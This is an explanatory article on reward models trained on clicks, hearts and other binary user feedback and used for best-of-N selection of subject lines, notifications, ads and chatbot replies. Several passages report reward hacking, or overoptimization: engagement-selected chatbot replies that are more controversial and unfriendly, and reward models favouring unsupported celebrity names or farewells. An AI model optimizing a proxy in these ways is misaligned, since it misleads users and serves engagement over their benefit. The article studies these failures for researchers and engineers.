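# Reward models trained on binary user feedback for choosing among generated texts

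## How a reward model picks one text from several

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a text a numerical score, taking its context into account. Companies train such models on binary user feedback, meaning yes-or-no signals such as whether a person clicked an email or liked a chatbot's reply. They then use the scores to choose among several texts that a language model has written for the same slot, and users see only the highest-scored one. Companies have used this method to choose email subject lines, push notifications and chatbot replies shown to the public.

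Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, emails its users single posts by their neighbours, and each email needs a subject line. One post concerned a petition about backyard chickens in Papillion, Nebraska. Nextdoor's old rule copied the opening words of the post, which gave "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get". ChatGPT wrote "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!" for the same post. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023) report in *Let AI Entertain You* that when Nextdoor sent each line to a different group of users, ChatGPT's line drew clicks at only 56% of the rate of the other, although it was more informative. They think ChatGPT's line looked like marketing. For other posts, ChatGPT's line did better. Its line about a boyfriend who had left and taken the only car got more clicks than the old rule's "Good morning neighbors." Nextdoor could therefore benefit from predicting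 which line would do better for each post before sending any emails.

A language model, called the generator, writes the texts, and a reward model picks one. The generator draws each word partly at random, so the same instructions can yield many different texts. The texts written for a single slot are called candidates. Engineers often widen the range of candidates on purpose. Nextdoor included the line produced by its rule alongside those written by ChatGPT. *PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, has its generator write push notifications in several set styles, such as suspense or emotion.

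The second model, the reward model, comes in two designs. A pointwise reward model reads one text at a time. Nextdoor's version answers yes or no to whether a line is an excellent subject line for the post, and the probability it gives to "yes" is the score. A pairwise reward model reads two texts together and predicts which will do better. Kuaishou's version outputs the probability that one notification will draw more clicks than the other. The two names refer to what the model reads, which may differ from the form of its training data. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes a pointwise model trained on records of pairs.

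### Best-of-N

The usual selection procedure is best-of-N, where N is the number of candidates. In the definition that Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) give in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, it has these steps:

1. The generator receives a prompt x (for Nextdoor, the post plus instructions) and independently writes N candidates, y₁ to y_N.
2. The reward model gives each candidate a score, r(x, yᵢ).
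3. The system shows the candidate with the highest score and discards the others.

Choosing one text from N candidates takes N generations and N scorings. A pairwise reward model needs N − 1 calls if the winner of each comparison is compared with the next candidate. Generation tends to take more compute than scoring because the reward model can be much smaller. Kuaishou's generator, for example, has 8 billion parameters and its reward model about 300 million. Storing the chosen text for reuse also saves compute. Nextdoor sends each post about 600 times on average and stores the winning line, so it generates and scores candidates once per 600 emails. A chatbot's reply goes to one person once, so the operator has to generate and score all N candidates at every turn.

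The candidates do not depend on one another, so a server with spare capacity can generate them all at once, and the user waits only as long as the slowest one takes. On a busy server, some candidates have to queue. Jacobson and colleagues propose handling this in two stages. The server generates a first batch, records its best score and how long it took, and generates a second batch only if the expected gain in score outweighs the expected extra waiting time.

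Each extra candidate raises the expected best score by less than the one before. If each score is converted to its percentile among all the texts the generator might write for that prompt, as Jacobson and colleagues do, the best of N candidates has an average percentile of N/(N + 1), barring ties. That is 50% for one candidate, 67% for two, 83% for five, 94% for sixteen and 98% for sixty-four. A reward model that output random numbers would produce the same percentages, so a higher score after best-of-N is not by itself evidence that users will click more.

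### Selecting a text or training the generator

Best-of-N acts at serving time and doesn't change the generator. Engineers can also use the same reward model to train the generator, as Jiang and colleagues did at Meta with a system that writes variations of advertisements. The generator writes an ad, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the generator to make high-scoring text more likely. Penalties discourage long ads and large departures from the original generator. After such training, generating a single text may be enough.

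In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built a system that answers questions by browsing the web. They trained the generator against a reward model, and they also used the reward model to pick the best of 4, 16 or 64 answers. Picking required no further training but more computation per answer. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) chose selection for the chatbot app Chai because it was a quick way to use their reward model before attempting to train against it.

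Training a generator with a reward model is riskier than using the reward model only to select among the generator's outputs, because training can push the generator toward texts it would otherwise almost never write. Bie and colleagues explored both approaches at Kuaishou, where clicks on video notifications often rise when the text mentions a pop idol or a specific number. They warn that a generator trained on clicks can learn to favour such details over the facts of the video, so they kept to selection. They give no figures for the problem. Best-of-N selection has the same weakness in a milder form, since the reward model may well give the highest score to a candidate that contains an unsupported celebrity name.

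*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta in which a generator writes five variants of an ad and a reward model ranks them. The ranked list goes into the generator's prompt, and the generator writes five more. The scores thus influence the later variants without changing the generator's parameters. People then review the top candidates, and a live experiment determines which of them runs.

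The literature often calls best-of-N "rejection sampling", a term with two other meanings, including the filtering of training data. In *Lecture 2* of his course on learning from human feedback, Lambert uses the term for generating many texts, keeping those with the highest scores and training the generator on them. He describes best-of-N as the same process without the training. Filtering can leave some prompts without a text, while a live system has to show one for every prompt. In Lambert's small example of five prompts with four texts each, keeping the five highest scores overall takes two texts from one prompt and none from another.

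The other meaning of rejection sampling comes from statistics, where it is a way to sample from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. Draws are taken from an easier distribution, and each is accepted with a probability that depends on how much likelier it is under the target. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) connects this procedure to best-of-N. A text with score r is accepted with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the best score among the candidates and β is set higher when the reward model is trusted less. With β at 0.5, a text one point below the best is accepted about 14% of the time. With a very large β, nearly every text is accepted. As β approaches zero, which corresponds to complete trust in the reward model, only the top text is accepted, as in best-of-N.

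### Feedback, tests and prompts

Suppose 1,000 people receive an email with one subject line and 30 of them click. Each click or non-click is a piece of binary feedback on that line. The click-through rate, clicks divided by the number of times people were shown the text, is 3%. If another 1,000 people receive the same email with a different subject line and 24 click, the rate for that line is 2.4%. Comparing the two rates gives one piece of pairwise feedback, which is that the first line did better. The second line's lift, its relative change in click-through rate against the first, is −20%. (Zeng and colleagues also use a "lift ratio", which here would be 0.8.) With this many recipients, chance alone could easily produce a gap of six clicks, so a single comparison can easily favor the worse line.

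Comparing two versions is informative only if the groups of users who see them are alike, so an A/B test assigns users to the versions at random. Jiang and colleagues randomly assigned 34,849 advertisers to an old or a new ad generator for ten weeks and reported a 6.7% relative increase in click-through rate, which would raise a rate of 3.0% to 3.2%. Their training data came from past ads that each ran with several texts while the image and target audience stayed the same.

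Prompt engineering is a less resource-intensive alternative to a reward model. It changes the instructions or examples given to the generator and requires no training on user feedback. Nextdoor prompts ChatGPT to copy the post's most interesting phrase word for word, stay within about ten words, put the important words first and leave out people's names. The company chose this prompt by A/B test, so it used user feedback to select one set of instructions for every post. A reward model applies feedback to each post separately. For a health alert, for instance, Nextdoor's reward model selected the post's opening words over ChatGPT's summary, a choice Zeng and colleagues attribute to the opening's urgency.

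Learning from such records is older than today's language models. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trace their reward model to research on ranking search results, and some of that research used clicks. They hired people to compare summaries of Reddit posts, released about 65,000 of the comparisons, and used the resulting reward model to train a generator. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, trained rankers on 133 million pairs, largely built from the replies and votes on Reddit comments, and used them to rank machine-written replies. They argued that no single annotator can judge how engaging a reply is.

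Chai and Nextdoor brought the approach into commercial products in 2023, using data from their own users. This saves a company the expense of annotators, but user behaviour provides noisy data. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the training of chatbots in production, still relies mainly on a model of curated preferences and uses models of user behaviour only in support, because the behavioural signals stay noisy even after heavy filtering.

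### Score, response and benefit

The predicted score is the number the reward model gives a text before any user sees it. If the model was trained on pairs, only differences between scores in the same context are meaningful, so a score of 0.7 doesn't predict a click-through rate, and scores from two different posts can't be meaningfully compared.

The measured response is what users did when they saw the text. Some responses follow more directly from the text than others. Jiang and colleagues use clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which matter more to advertisers but are too rare to give a clear signal. Chai's commercial goal is for users to come back weeks later, and Irvine and colleagues use conversation length as a substitute that can be measured sooner.

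Neither a reward model's score nor a click directly measures whether a text helped the user. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) selected from 20 chatbot replies the one with the highest predicted chance of getting an answer from the user. By their count, 24.5% of the selected replies were controversial, against 17.0% of the chatbot's ordinary replies, and 12.5% were unfriendly, against 9.0%. Human judges liked the selected replies no better than the ordinary ones. When the researchers instead selected for a joyful user response of at least five words, the controversial share fell to 8.5%. The choice of signal therefore changed the character of the selected replies, but the researchers did not test them on live users, so the experiment cannot show whether provocative replies would have kept people talking.

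The text with the highest predicted score can still get a poor response from users. In the main experiment of Lee and colleagues, the ad with the highest predicted score ranked 43rd of 50 by actual response. This can happen even when the model is accurate on old data. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model can be accurate on average and still fail at the top of its own ranking, because picking the highest score favors texts that the model has overrated.

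The main question is whether candidates with higher predicted scores also get better responses from real users. The match need not be close for the method to be worthwhile, as long as the top-scored candidate does better, on average, than what the company would otherwise have shown, by enough to cover the cost of the extra candidates. Offline scores cannot establish this. When Zeng and colleagues added candidates, the average score of the winning subject line rose, but they noted that only an online experiment could show how much of the increase would carry over to users' behaviour.

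## Turning clicks, reactions and conversations into training labels

User logs record that a person clicked an email, sent another message or tapped a heart. To train a reward model, engineers write a rule that converts these logs into labels, which are either a 1 or 0 for a single text or the winner of a pair. They also choose a loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from the labels. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss.

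### The two losses

For single yes-or-no labels, the usual loss is binary cross-entropy:

loss = −[s · log p + (1 − s) · log(1 − p)]

Here s is the label (1 for yes, 0 for no), log is the natural logarithm, and p is the model's predicted probability of a yes for text y in context x. The model computes a raw score u(x, y), which can be any real number, and the logistic function, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), turns that score into p.

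Suppose the model predicts a 5% chance of a click. The loss is −log 0.05, about 3.0, if the user clicks, and −log 0.95, about 0.05, if the user doesn't. If 5 of 100 users click, the average loss is about 0.199. Predicting 2% or 10% for the same users gives about 0.215. The average is lowest when the prediction equals the actual click rate, so a model trained with this loss learns to estimate that rate.

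For pairs, the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry loss, which comes from a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The winning text is y_w, the losing text is y_l, and r is the reward model's score. Applying the logistic function to r(y_w) − r(y_l) gives the model's probability that the winner beats the loser. If the winner scores 1.2 and the loser 0.4, the difference is 0.8, the probability is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the scores are swapped, the probability drops to 0.31 and the loss rises to 1.17.

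The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both changes nothing, and scores from different contexts can't be compared. *CharacterFlywheel* reports this problem in an attempt to find difficult prompts by looking for low average scores. Longer conversations had systematically lower scores, and the resulting sample over-represented role-play and romantic chats fourfold.

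Jiang and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry loss to train their pointwise model on pairs. A pairwise model can use binary cross-entropy instead, with the winner's position as the label. Nextdoor's engineers also train a pointwise model on comparisons, but they split each pair into two single examples, with "Yes" as the target for the winner and "No" for the loser.

### Label rules at Nextdoor, Chai and Meta

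Nextdoor's labels come from its A/B tests of ChatGPT's subject lines against the posts' opening words. Zeng and colleagues labeled ChatGPT's line the winner if its click rate was more than 1.10 times that of the opening words, and the loser if its click rate was less than 0.90 times theirs. They discarded posts with ratios in between or with fewer than 300 sends. This left about 50,000 training examples, and ChatGPT's line won in 40% of them. They considered discarding nearly identical pairs too, but kept them because an emoji or a trailing "..." might account for a real difference in clicks.

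Chai labels each chatbot reply on its own because there is usually no second group of users whose reaction to a different reply could serve as a comparison. Irvine and colleagues tried several labeling rules on a dataset of 50 million partial conversations, in which each conversation appears once for every reply the chatbot made.

One rule uses continuation as the signal, giving the last K replies in a conversation a 0 and all earlier ones a 1. With K = 2, a conversation of ten replies yields eight 1s and two 0s. The rule assumes that the last replies lost the user's interest, which is only sometimes true, since every conversation ends and some end for reasons unrelated to the replies. *CharacterFlywheel* uses a similar signal but requires the user to reply within ten minutes.

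Another Chai rule labels a reply 0 if the user pressed the app's button to request a different one, and 1 otherwise. Chai also asks for star ratings on 5% of replies, and a reply counts as positive if its rating reaches a chosen threshold. Users gave the maximum of four stars in 84.3% of ratings and a single star in 1.6%, so a threshold of two stars leaves very few negative examples. Irvine and colleagues also combined two signals, labeling a reply 1 only if the conversation continued for two more user messages and the user didn't ask for a replacement. The choice of rule made a large difference in Chai's trials with users.

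Meta's chatbot lets users react to a reply with a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe P[Love], a reward model that predicts the probability of a heart. They chose hearts because the signal is clearly positive, common enough at Meta's scale, and associated with users returning. Users who gave hearts to a ten-percentage-point larger share of replies on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is a correlation, and satisfied people may be more likely both to give hearts and to return.

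Only about 0.1% of replies receive a heart. Han and colleagues assembled a million examples and raised the share of hearted replies to 10%. At the natural rate, finding those 100,000 hearted replies takes around 100 million replies. Each example contains up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's reply and the label.

Raising the share of positives in the training set inflates the predicted probabilities. Suppose 0.1% of replies get a heart in real traffic, but 10% of the training examples have one. The odds of a heart (the probability of a heart divided by the probability of none) are then 1 to 999 in traffic and 1 to 9 in the training set, which is 111 times higher. If the unhearted examples are a random sample, dividing the model's predicted odds by 111 gives the real odds. A predicted probability of 50% becomes about 0.9%, and 10% becomes 0.1%. Because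 the correction divides every text's odds by the same number, it doesn't change their order, and best-of-N picks the same reply with or without it.

### Chance in the labels

Nextdoor's rule can declare a winner when neither line is better. Suppose both lines have a true click rate of 5% and each goes to 300 people, an even split of the 600 emails that an average post generates. Each line then gets 15 clicks on average, with a standard deviation of just under 4. If one line gets 15, the rule discards the post only if the other gets 14, 15 or 16. The ratio falls outside the band from 0.90 to 1.10 about 78% of the time, and each of those posts would receive a label that reflects only chance.

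When one line is better, the label is more informative but still often wrong. With true click rates of 6% and 5%, the rule picks the better line about 60% of the time, picks the worse one about 20% of the time and discards the rest, so about a quarter of the labels it keeps are wrong. If Nextdoor's minimum of 300 sends counts both groups together, labels for posts with the fewest sends are even noisier. But with 30,000 sends per line, two lines with equal true click rates would fall outside the band less than 1% of the time. A fixed margin filters out little noise when samples are small, which may be why Zeng and colleagues found that changing it made little difference to their model.

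One of the reward model's listed errors illustrates the problem. Both subject lines read "Mike's Carwash scratched my car", at least as printed, but the data record ChatGPT's version as the winner. The reward model picked the other one, which counted against its accuracy.

Jiang and colleagues required at least 2,000 impressions for each ad text. At a click rate of 3%, a text with 2,000 impressions would get about 60 clicks, with a standard deviation of nearly 8, so its observed rate can easily be an eighth too high or too low. To compensate, they trained on about 7 million pairs. Their model picked the text with the higher click rate in roughly 57% of pairs it had not seen. The data have a second source of error, because Meta's tool for running several texts in one ad shifts delivery toward the more engaging ones, so the two texts in a pair may have reached somewhat different audiences.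 Lee and colleagues, who also worked on ads at Meta, took their pairs from experiments that assigned texts at random.

Random label errors seem to do less harm in training than in testing. In a *CharacterFlywheel* experiment, three annotators judged each pair of chatbot replies. The researchers trained one model only on pairs with unanimous verdicts and another on a single verdict drawn at random for each pair. On a test set of unanimous pairs, the two pointwise models scored 70.9% and 71.0%, against 66.8% for a model without this training. On a test set with one random verdict per pair, no model scored much above 60%, and the training made almost no difference. Unanimous pairs are also easier, which explains part of the gap between the test sets. Still, the experiment suggests that a model can learn a usable ordering from noisy labels yet score poorly when tested on them.

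Wrong labels make reported accuracies hard to interpret. Suppose a quarter of the test labels are wrong, independently of the model's own mistakes. A perfect model would score 75%, and a model that scored 67% would be choosing the better text about 84% of the time. Nobody outside Nextdoor can tell how close this example is to Nextdoor's case, because the label error rate depends on click rates and sends per post, which Zeng and colleagues don't report in enough detail.

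Labels also go out of date. The preference model that Meta trained on annotations up to September 2024 was right on 72.5% of pairs from its latest batch but only 57.2% of pairs from the next batch, collected about a month later. For annotators who chatted with the bot live, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, which is no better than guessing. Training on the newer batches restored most of the accuracy. Nextdoor checks its reward model against fresh clicks every day and retrains it if accuracy falls by more than 10%.

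### Biases in the feedback

Random variation in user feedback averages out with enough data, but systematic differences between what users like and what they react to remain. *CharacterFlywheel* lists four of these differences. Users often give a thumbs-up to a concrete answer but not to the clarifying question before it, so a model trained on thumbs-up learns to favour wordy answers over questions. Users also tend to react at the end of a chat, where thanks and good wishes are common. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs widely between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can reduce its loss by recognising the use without judging the reply. Lastly, the models gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns.

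Some of these biases probably do more damage than others under best-of-N, because all the candidates for a reply share the same earlier turns and user request. If a reward model gives a bonus to everything in a romantic role-play, every candidate gets the bonus and the winner stays the same. The bias still does indirect harm, because the model has learned to tell conversations apart and has learned less about replies. A bias toward long answers or farewells is worse, because candidates differ in length and in whether they say goodbye, so it can change which one wins. A topic bias can also affect the choice if a candidate steers the chat toward a topic that attracts reactions.

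P[Love] has the harmful kind. In its training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. The model also sometimes gives correct refusals low scores, since few people put a heart on a refusal. Han and colleagues tried filtering out such examples with a safety classifier, saw only marginal improvement, and went back to unfiltered data with a separate safety model alongside. They also found P[Love] poor at telling factual from non-factual replies, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

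The absence of a reaction is ambiguous too. A user who doesn't heart a reply may have disliked it, or may have loved it but never use hearts. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as two connected problems. Clicks, copies and skips provide no definite negative examples, and some replies are more likely than others to prompt a reaction, regardless of their quality. The method uses an additional model to sort the training examples into four hidden groups, which are then used to derive a training objective that is unbiased in theory. It improved reward models on benchmark datasets, which is weaker evidence than a trial with users would be.

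People who leave explicit ratings are few and unrepresentative. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) estimated how much error this can cause. They took 20,000 chatbot answers scored by GPT-4, treated the scores as the truth, and simulated users who rate more often when dissatisfied. Among the answers they analysed, 62.5% were good. The plain average of the ratings was off by 2.5 percentage points when satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to rate. When dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to rate, the average gave an estimate of 26%, and when they were up to thirty times as likely, the error grew to 43 percentage points.

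A standard correction is inverse-probability weighting, which gives more weight to ratings on topics where few people leave any. It raised the estimate only to 38%, because it adjusts for differences between topics but not for differences in how likely satisfied and dissatisfied users are to rate within a topic. Those differences can't be estimated from the data alone. Suppose 1,000 replies on a topic receive 100 ratings, 30 of them positive. Then 30% of the replies were good if all users are equally likely to rate, but 68% were good if dissatisfied users are five times as likely to rate as satisfied ones.

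Morandi and Viswanathan therefore add outside knowledge. They assume that satisfied users typically rate about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users do so around two and a half times as often, with room for variation by topic. With these assumptions, their estimate rose to 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. But when satisfied and dissatisfied users rated equally often in the simulation, this method was off by 12.5 points, and the plain average was much closer.

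Their correction applies to average quality over a whole system. Choosing among candidates is less demanding because only their order matters. If dissatisfied users were five times as likely as satisfied ones to rate every kind of reply, the odds of a positive rating would fall by the same factor for every reply and the ranking would stay the same, as it does when hearts are upsampled. The ranking becomes less reliable when the factor depends on the text, for example if people complain about a wrong answer but leave without rating a dull one. Click rates avoid part of this problem because Nextdoor counts everyone who was sent the email, including those who ignored it.

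### Pointwise and pairwise models compared

Nextdoor and Meta's ad team came to opposite conclusions about whether pointwise or pairwise reward models work better. At Nextdoor, Zeng and colleagues report that their best pointwise model was right on 66.85% of pairs and their best pairwise model on 64.98%. At Meta, Jiang and colleagues found that a pointwise model was worse at ordering similar ad texts and chose a pairwise model, though they give no figures for the comparison.

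The two teams compared different things. Meta's pointwise model learned to predict each ad text's click rate from the text alone, but click rates depend heavily on everything else about an ad. Suppose two texts for a restaurant get 4.0% and 4.4%, and two texts for an estate agent get 1.0% and 1.1%. The difference between the two businesses accounts for more than 99% of the variance in these four rates, so a model can predict them very well by recognising restaurants, without learning which text is better. Training on pairs from the same ad removes this difference. Lee and colleagues avoid comparing raw click rates across experiments for the same reason, citing differences in audience, season, placement and campaign goal.

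Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) analyse this mathematically in *Pointwise or Pairwise*. They write the expected response as f(x, y) + b(x), where f is the part the model can learn and b is an effect of the context alone. A pointwise model has to fit the sum, and if it cannot represent b, part of its error remains however much data it gets. The pairwise method subtracts the responses to two texts in the same context, which cancels b. But the model then learns only from differences, and when it represents the texts in a context similarly, these carry little information and the estimates can become less precise. For linear models, they prove that neither method is always better. Their pairwise method fits numerical differences in response, so the result applies to the Bradley-Terry loss only by analogy.

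At Nextdoor, both the pointwise and pairwise designs already had the benefit of comparing within a context. Every post contributed one "Yes" and one "No" to the pointwise training set, so recognising the post did not help predict the label. There is little evidence on whether reading the two lines side by side improves the model's judgement. The pairwise model was ahead after one pass through the training data (61.71% against 59.77%) and after two (64.98% against 61.40%), but it then stopped improving and the pointwise model overtook it. If the test set had 1,000 posts, a plausible size, each accuracy would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the final gap of 1.9 points might mean little.

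The experiment with three annotators in *CharacterFlywheel* made a similar comparison, since both of its models learned from pairs, but its result points in the other direction. On pairs where the annotators were unanimous, the pairwise models were ahead by 1.5 to 2 points with every version of the training data. Nextdoor used the smallest GPT-3 model, while Meta's preference models generally start from one with 70 billion parameters. A larger model may be better at comparing two texts at once, but no one has isolated the effect of size. The safest conclusion is that pairs from the same context are valuable training data, and that reading both texts at once makes a small difference, which could be positive or negative.

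Companies that collect only reactions to single replies have no pairs to train on. Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy this loses, using a public dataset of annotators' preferences. They discarded one reply from each pair at random, labelled the other 1 or 0 according to whether annotators had preferred it, and trained a model with binary cross-entropy. It was only 3% less accurate at ranking replies than a model trained on the full pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the gap narrowed as the data grew. The test was easier than real use, however, because discarding replies at random made positive labels equally likely for every prompt. Users' heart reactions cluster in emotional conversations and at goodbyes, so a model trained on them can predict labels partly from the context instead of the reply.

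The same problem affects the usual accuracy measure for single labels. P[Love] scores a randomly chosen hearted reply above a randomly chosen unhearted one 85% of the time. But many of those pairs are replies to different messages, such as a warm farewell and a piece of code, while best-of-N only compares replies to the same message. The figure could be high even if the model were mediocre at ranking several replies to one message.

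Pointwise models, which score one text at a time, have practical advantages over pairwise models. A pairwise model can change its answer when the order of the texts changes. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on judging generated images, found that one model with 9 billion parameters gave inconsistent answers for 54.7% of pairs when the order was reversed. Nextdoor shuffles the order during training to reduce this problem. Comparing all pairs among five candidates takes ten calls to the model, or twenty in both orders, while a pointwise model needs five. Nextdoor avoids most of the pairwise calls by comparing only each winner with the next candidate, but a single wrong comparison can eliminate the best candidate.

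## What theory predicts when the scores are imperfect

A candidate's true value is the average response it would get if a very large number of users saw it. Suppose first that a reward model makes no errors, so it ranks candidates in order of their true values. Best-of-N then always shows the best of the N candidates. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that no other reward model can do better under best-of-N, but in training, it shows, a perfectly accurate reward model can produce a worse generator than a less accurate one.

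With a perfect reward model and no ties, the text chosen by best-of-N beats a fresh draw with probability N/(N + 1). The N candidates and the fresh draw are each equally likely to be the best of the N + 1 texts, so the fresh draw wins with probability only 1/(N + 1). N/(N + 1) is also the average percentile of the chosen text. The second candidate raises the probability of beating a fresh draw by 17 percentage points, and the sixth raises it by only 2.4.

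Duplicate texts reduce the gain from best-of-N. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that its win rate is at most N/(N + 1). If a generator writes only two subject lines, each half the time, best-of-N can't win more than 75% of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win.

### How far selection moves the output

Best-of-N changes how often users see each kind of text. The usual measure of this change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each text that best-of-N shows, take the probability of showing it, divide by the probability that the generator writes it in a single draw, and take the logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms, and it is zero if selection changes nothing. For best-of-N it is at most

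log N − (N − 1)/N

When the highest-scoring of N candidates is selected, a text at percentile u (as a fraction) wins if the other N − 1 all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1). Any of the N candidates could be that text, so selection multiplies its frequency by N·u^(N−1). The logarithm of this multiplier is log N + (N − 1) log u. Since log u averages −1/N among winners, the logarithm averages log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.19 for two candidates, 0.81 for five, 1.84 for sixteen and 3.17 for sixty-four.

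Beirami and colleagues show that the formula, which many earlier papers treated as exact, is an upper bound, and is close to the true divergence when the generator rarely writes the same text twice. In the example with two subject lines, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit.

The multiplier N·u^(N−1) is never larger than N. If the generator writes a certain kind of text once in 1,000 draws, best-of-5 picks it at most 5 times in 1,000, however much the reward model overrates it. Training the generator to score higher has no built-in limit on how much more often such text appears.

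### Expected gain when scores contain errors

The simplest model of an imperfect reward model treats the score S and the true value V as jointly normal with correlation r. Each follows a bell curve across the texts that the generator might write for one slot, and they are related by a straight line plus random scatter. If both are measured in standard deviations from their averages, then

V = r·S + e

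where e is random, averages zero and is independent of S. Best-of-N looks only at S, so e still averages zero for the winner. The winner's expected true value is therefore r times its expected score, and its expected score is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. This maximum is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.16 for five and 1.77 for sixteen. Going from five candidates to sixteen more than triples the generation cost and raises the expected gain by about half.

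Plant and animal breeders use the same calculation. In the version in *Statistical methods for the quantitative genetic analysis of high-throughput phenotyping data* (2019), the improvement from selecting on an imperfect index depends on how strict the selection is, how accurate the index is, and how much the trait varies genetically.

The winner's score usually overstates its true value. A candidate can win because it is good or because the reward model's error happens to favor it, and usually both contribute. Suppose the score equals the true value plus an independent error. The share of the score's variance that comes from true value is then r², which Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calls the score's reliability. If r is 0.5, on average only a quarter of the winner's lead in score reflects true value. With five candidates, the winner's score averages 2.33 standard deviations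 of true value above the generator's mean, but its true value averages only 0.58 above.

Economists call this effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. Multiplying every score's distance from the mean by r² would remove the overstatement in this model, but it wouldn't change which candidate wins.

The overstatement can be worse when a company shows a new text only if it outscores the existing one. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a single new candidate that is worse than the current version by one standard deviation of measurement error. The candidate appears better about 16% of the time, and in those cases the measurement overstates its value by 1.53 standard deviations on average.

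### From pairwise accuracy to expected gain

Companies usually report pairwise accuracy instead of a correlation. In the normal model, the difference between two candidates' scores and the difference between their true values also have correlation r. The reward model picks the better text when the two differences have the same sign, and for normal variables the probability of this is

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

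*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses the same normality assumptions to relate a reward model's accuracy to the true reward it delivers. Nextdoor's best reward model was 66.85% accurate, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. The table gives expected gains in standard deviations of true value and includes Meta's 57% for ad texts for comparison.

| Pairwise accuracy | Correlation r | Gain at N = 2 | Gain at N = 5 | Gain at N = 16 |
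|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 57% | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 66.85% | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 1.25 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.77 |

The effect of these gains on clicks depends on how much the candidates' click rates differ. Suppose the lines a generator writes for one post have an average click rate of 3%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. A gain of 0.59 standard deviations is then about 0.18 points, a lift of 6%. If the standard deviation is only 0.05 points, the same reward model produces a lift of 1%. A company may therefore gain more from varying its candidates more than from improving its reward model.

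Errors in the test labels make the correlation look too low. If a quarter of Nextdoor's labels were wrong, as in the earlier example, the true accuracy would be about 84% and the expected gain at five candidates would be about 1.0 instead of 0.59. But Nextdoor discarded pairs with similar click rates, so the remaining pairs are probably easier than average.

A bigger problem is that each of Nextdoor's test pairs contains one line written by ChatGPT and one taken from the post's opening words. A reward model can do well on such pairs by learning which posts have dull openings, but that doesn't help it choose among five lines that ChatGPT wrote for the same post.

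Similar candidates are also harder to rank. If r is 0.5 on the original pairs, and one generator's candidates vary half as much in true value while the scoring errors stay the same size, r drops to 0.28 and the accuracy to 59%. The expected gain from five candidates, in the original units, falls from 0.58 to 0.16. But the errors that matter may shrink too, because a bias shared by all five candidates doesn't affect the choice. Finding out which effect is larger requires a test on candidates from the same generator.

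### When more candidates stop helping

In the normal model, extra candidates always help a little, as long as r is positive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) points out that true value must rise with the score under these assumptions. In the paper's laboratory experiments, true value fell, so some other kind of error had to be at work. Selecting so hard on the score that true value stops improving or falls is called overoptimization, or reward hacking.

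Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show what determines the outcome. Let Q(u) be the average true value of texts whose score is at percentile u. The expected true value of best-of-N is then

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du

V(N) is an average of Q that puts more weight on the top percentiles as N grows. The formula assumes that the candidates are independent draws and that there are no ties, but it does not assume normal distributions. If Q rises throughout, more candidates never hurt. V(N) can decline only if Q turns downward somewhere, and the location of that turn determines how many candidates it takes for the decline to become noticeable. About 5% of winners come from the top 1% of scores when there are five candidates, and nearly half do when there are sixty-four. A fault confined to the top 1% would therefore do little damage to a system that chooses among five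 subject lines.

Q can start to fall as N grows if the reward model systematically overrates a fault that the generator sometimes produces. Suppose a reward model gives such a large bonus to unsupported celebrity names, the weakness that worried Kuaishou's engineers, that any notification containing one beats any notification without one. If the generator includes such a name in 10% of its candidates, the share of shown notifications with one is 1 − 0.9^N, which is 41% with five candidates and 81% with sixteen. A bonus this large is an extreme case, but it shows how best-of-N can make an occasional fault common.

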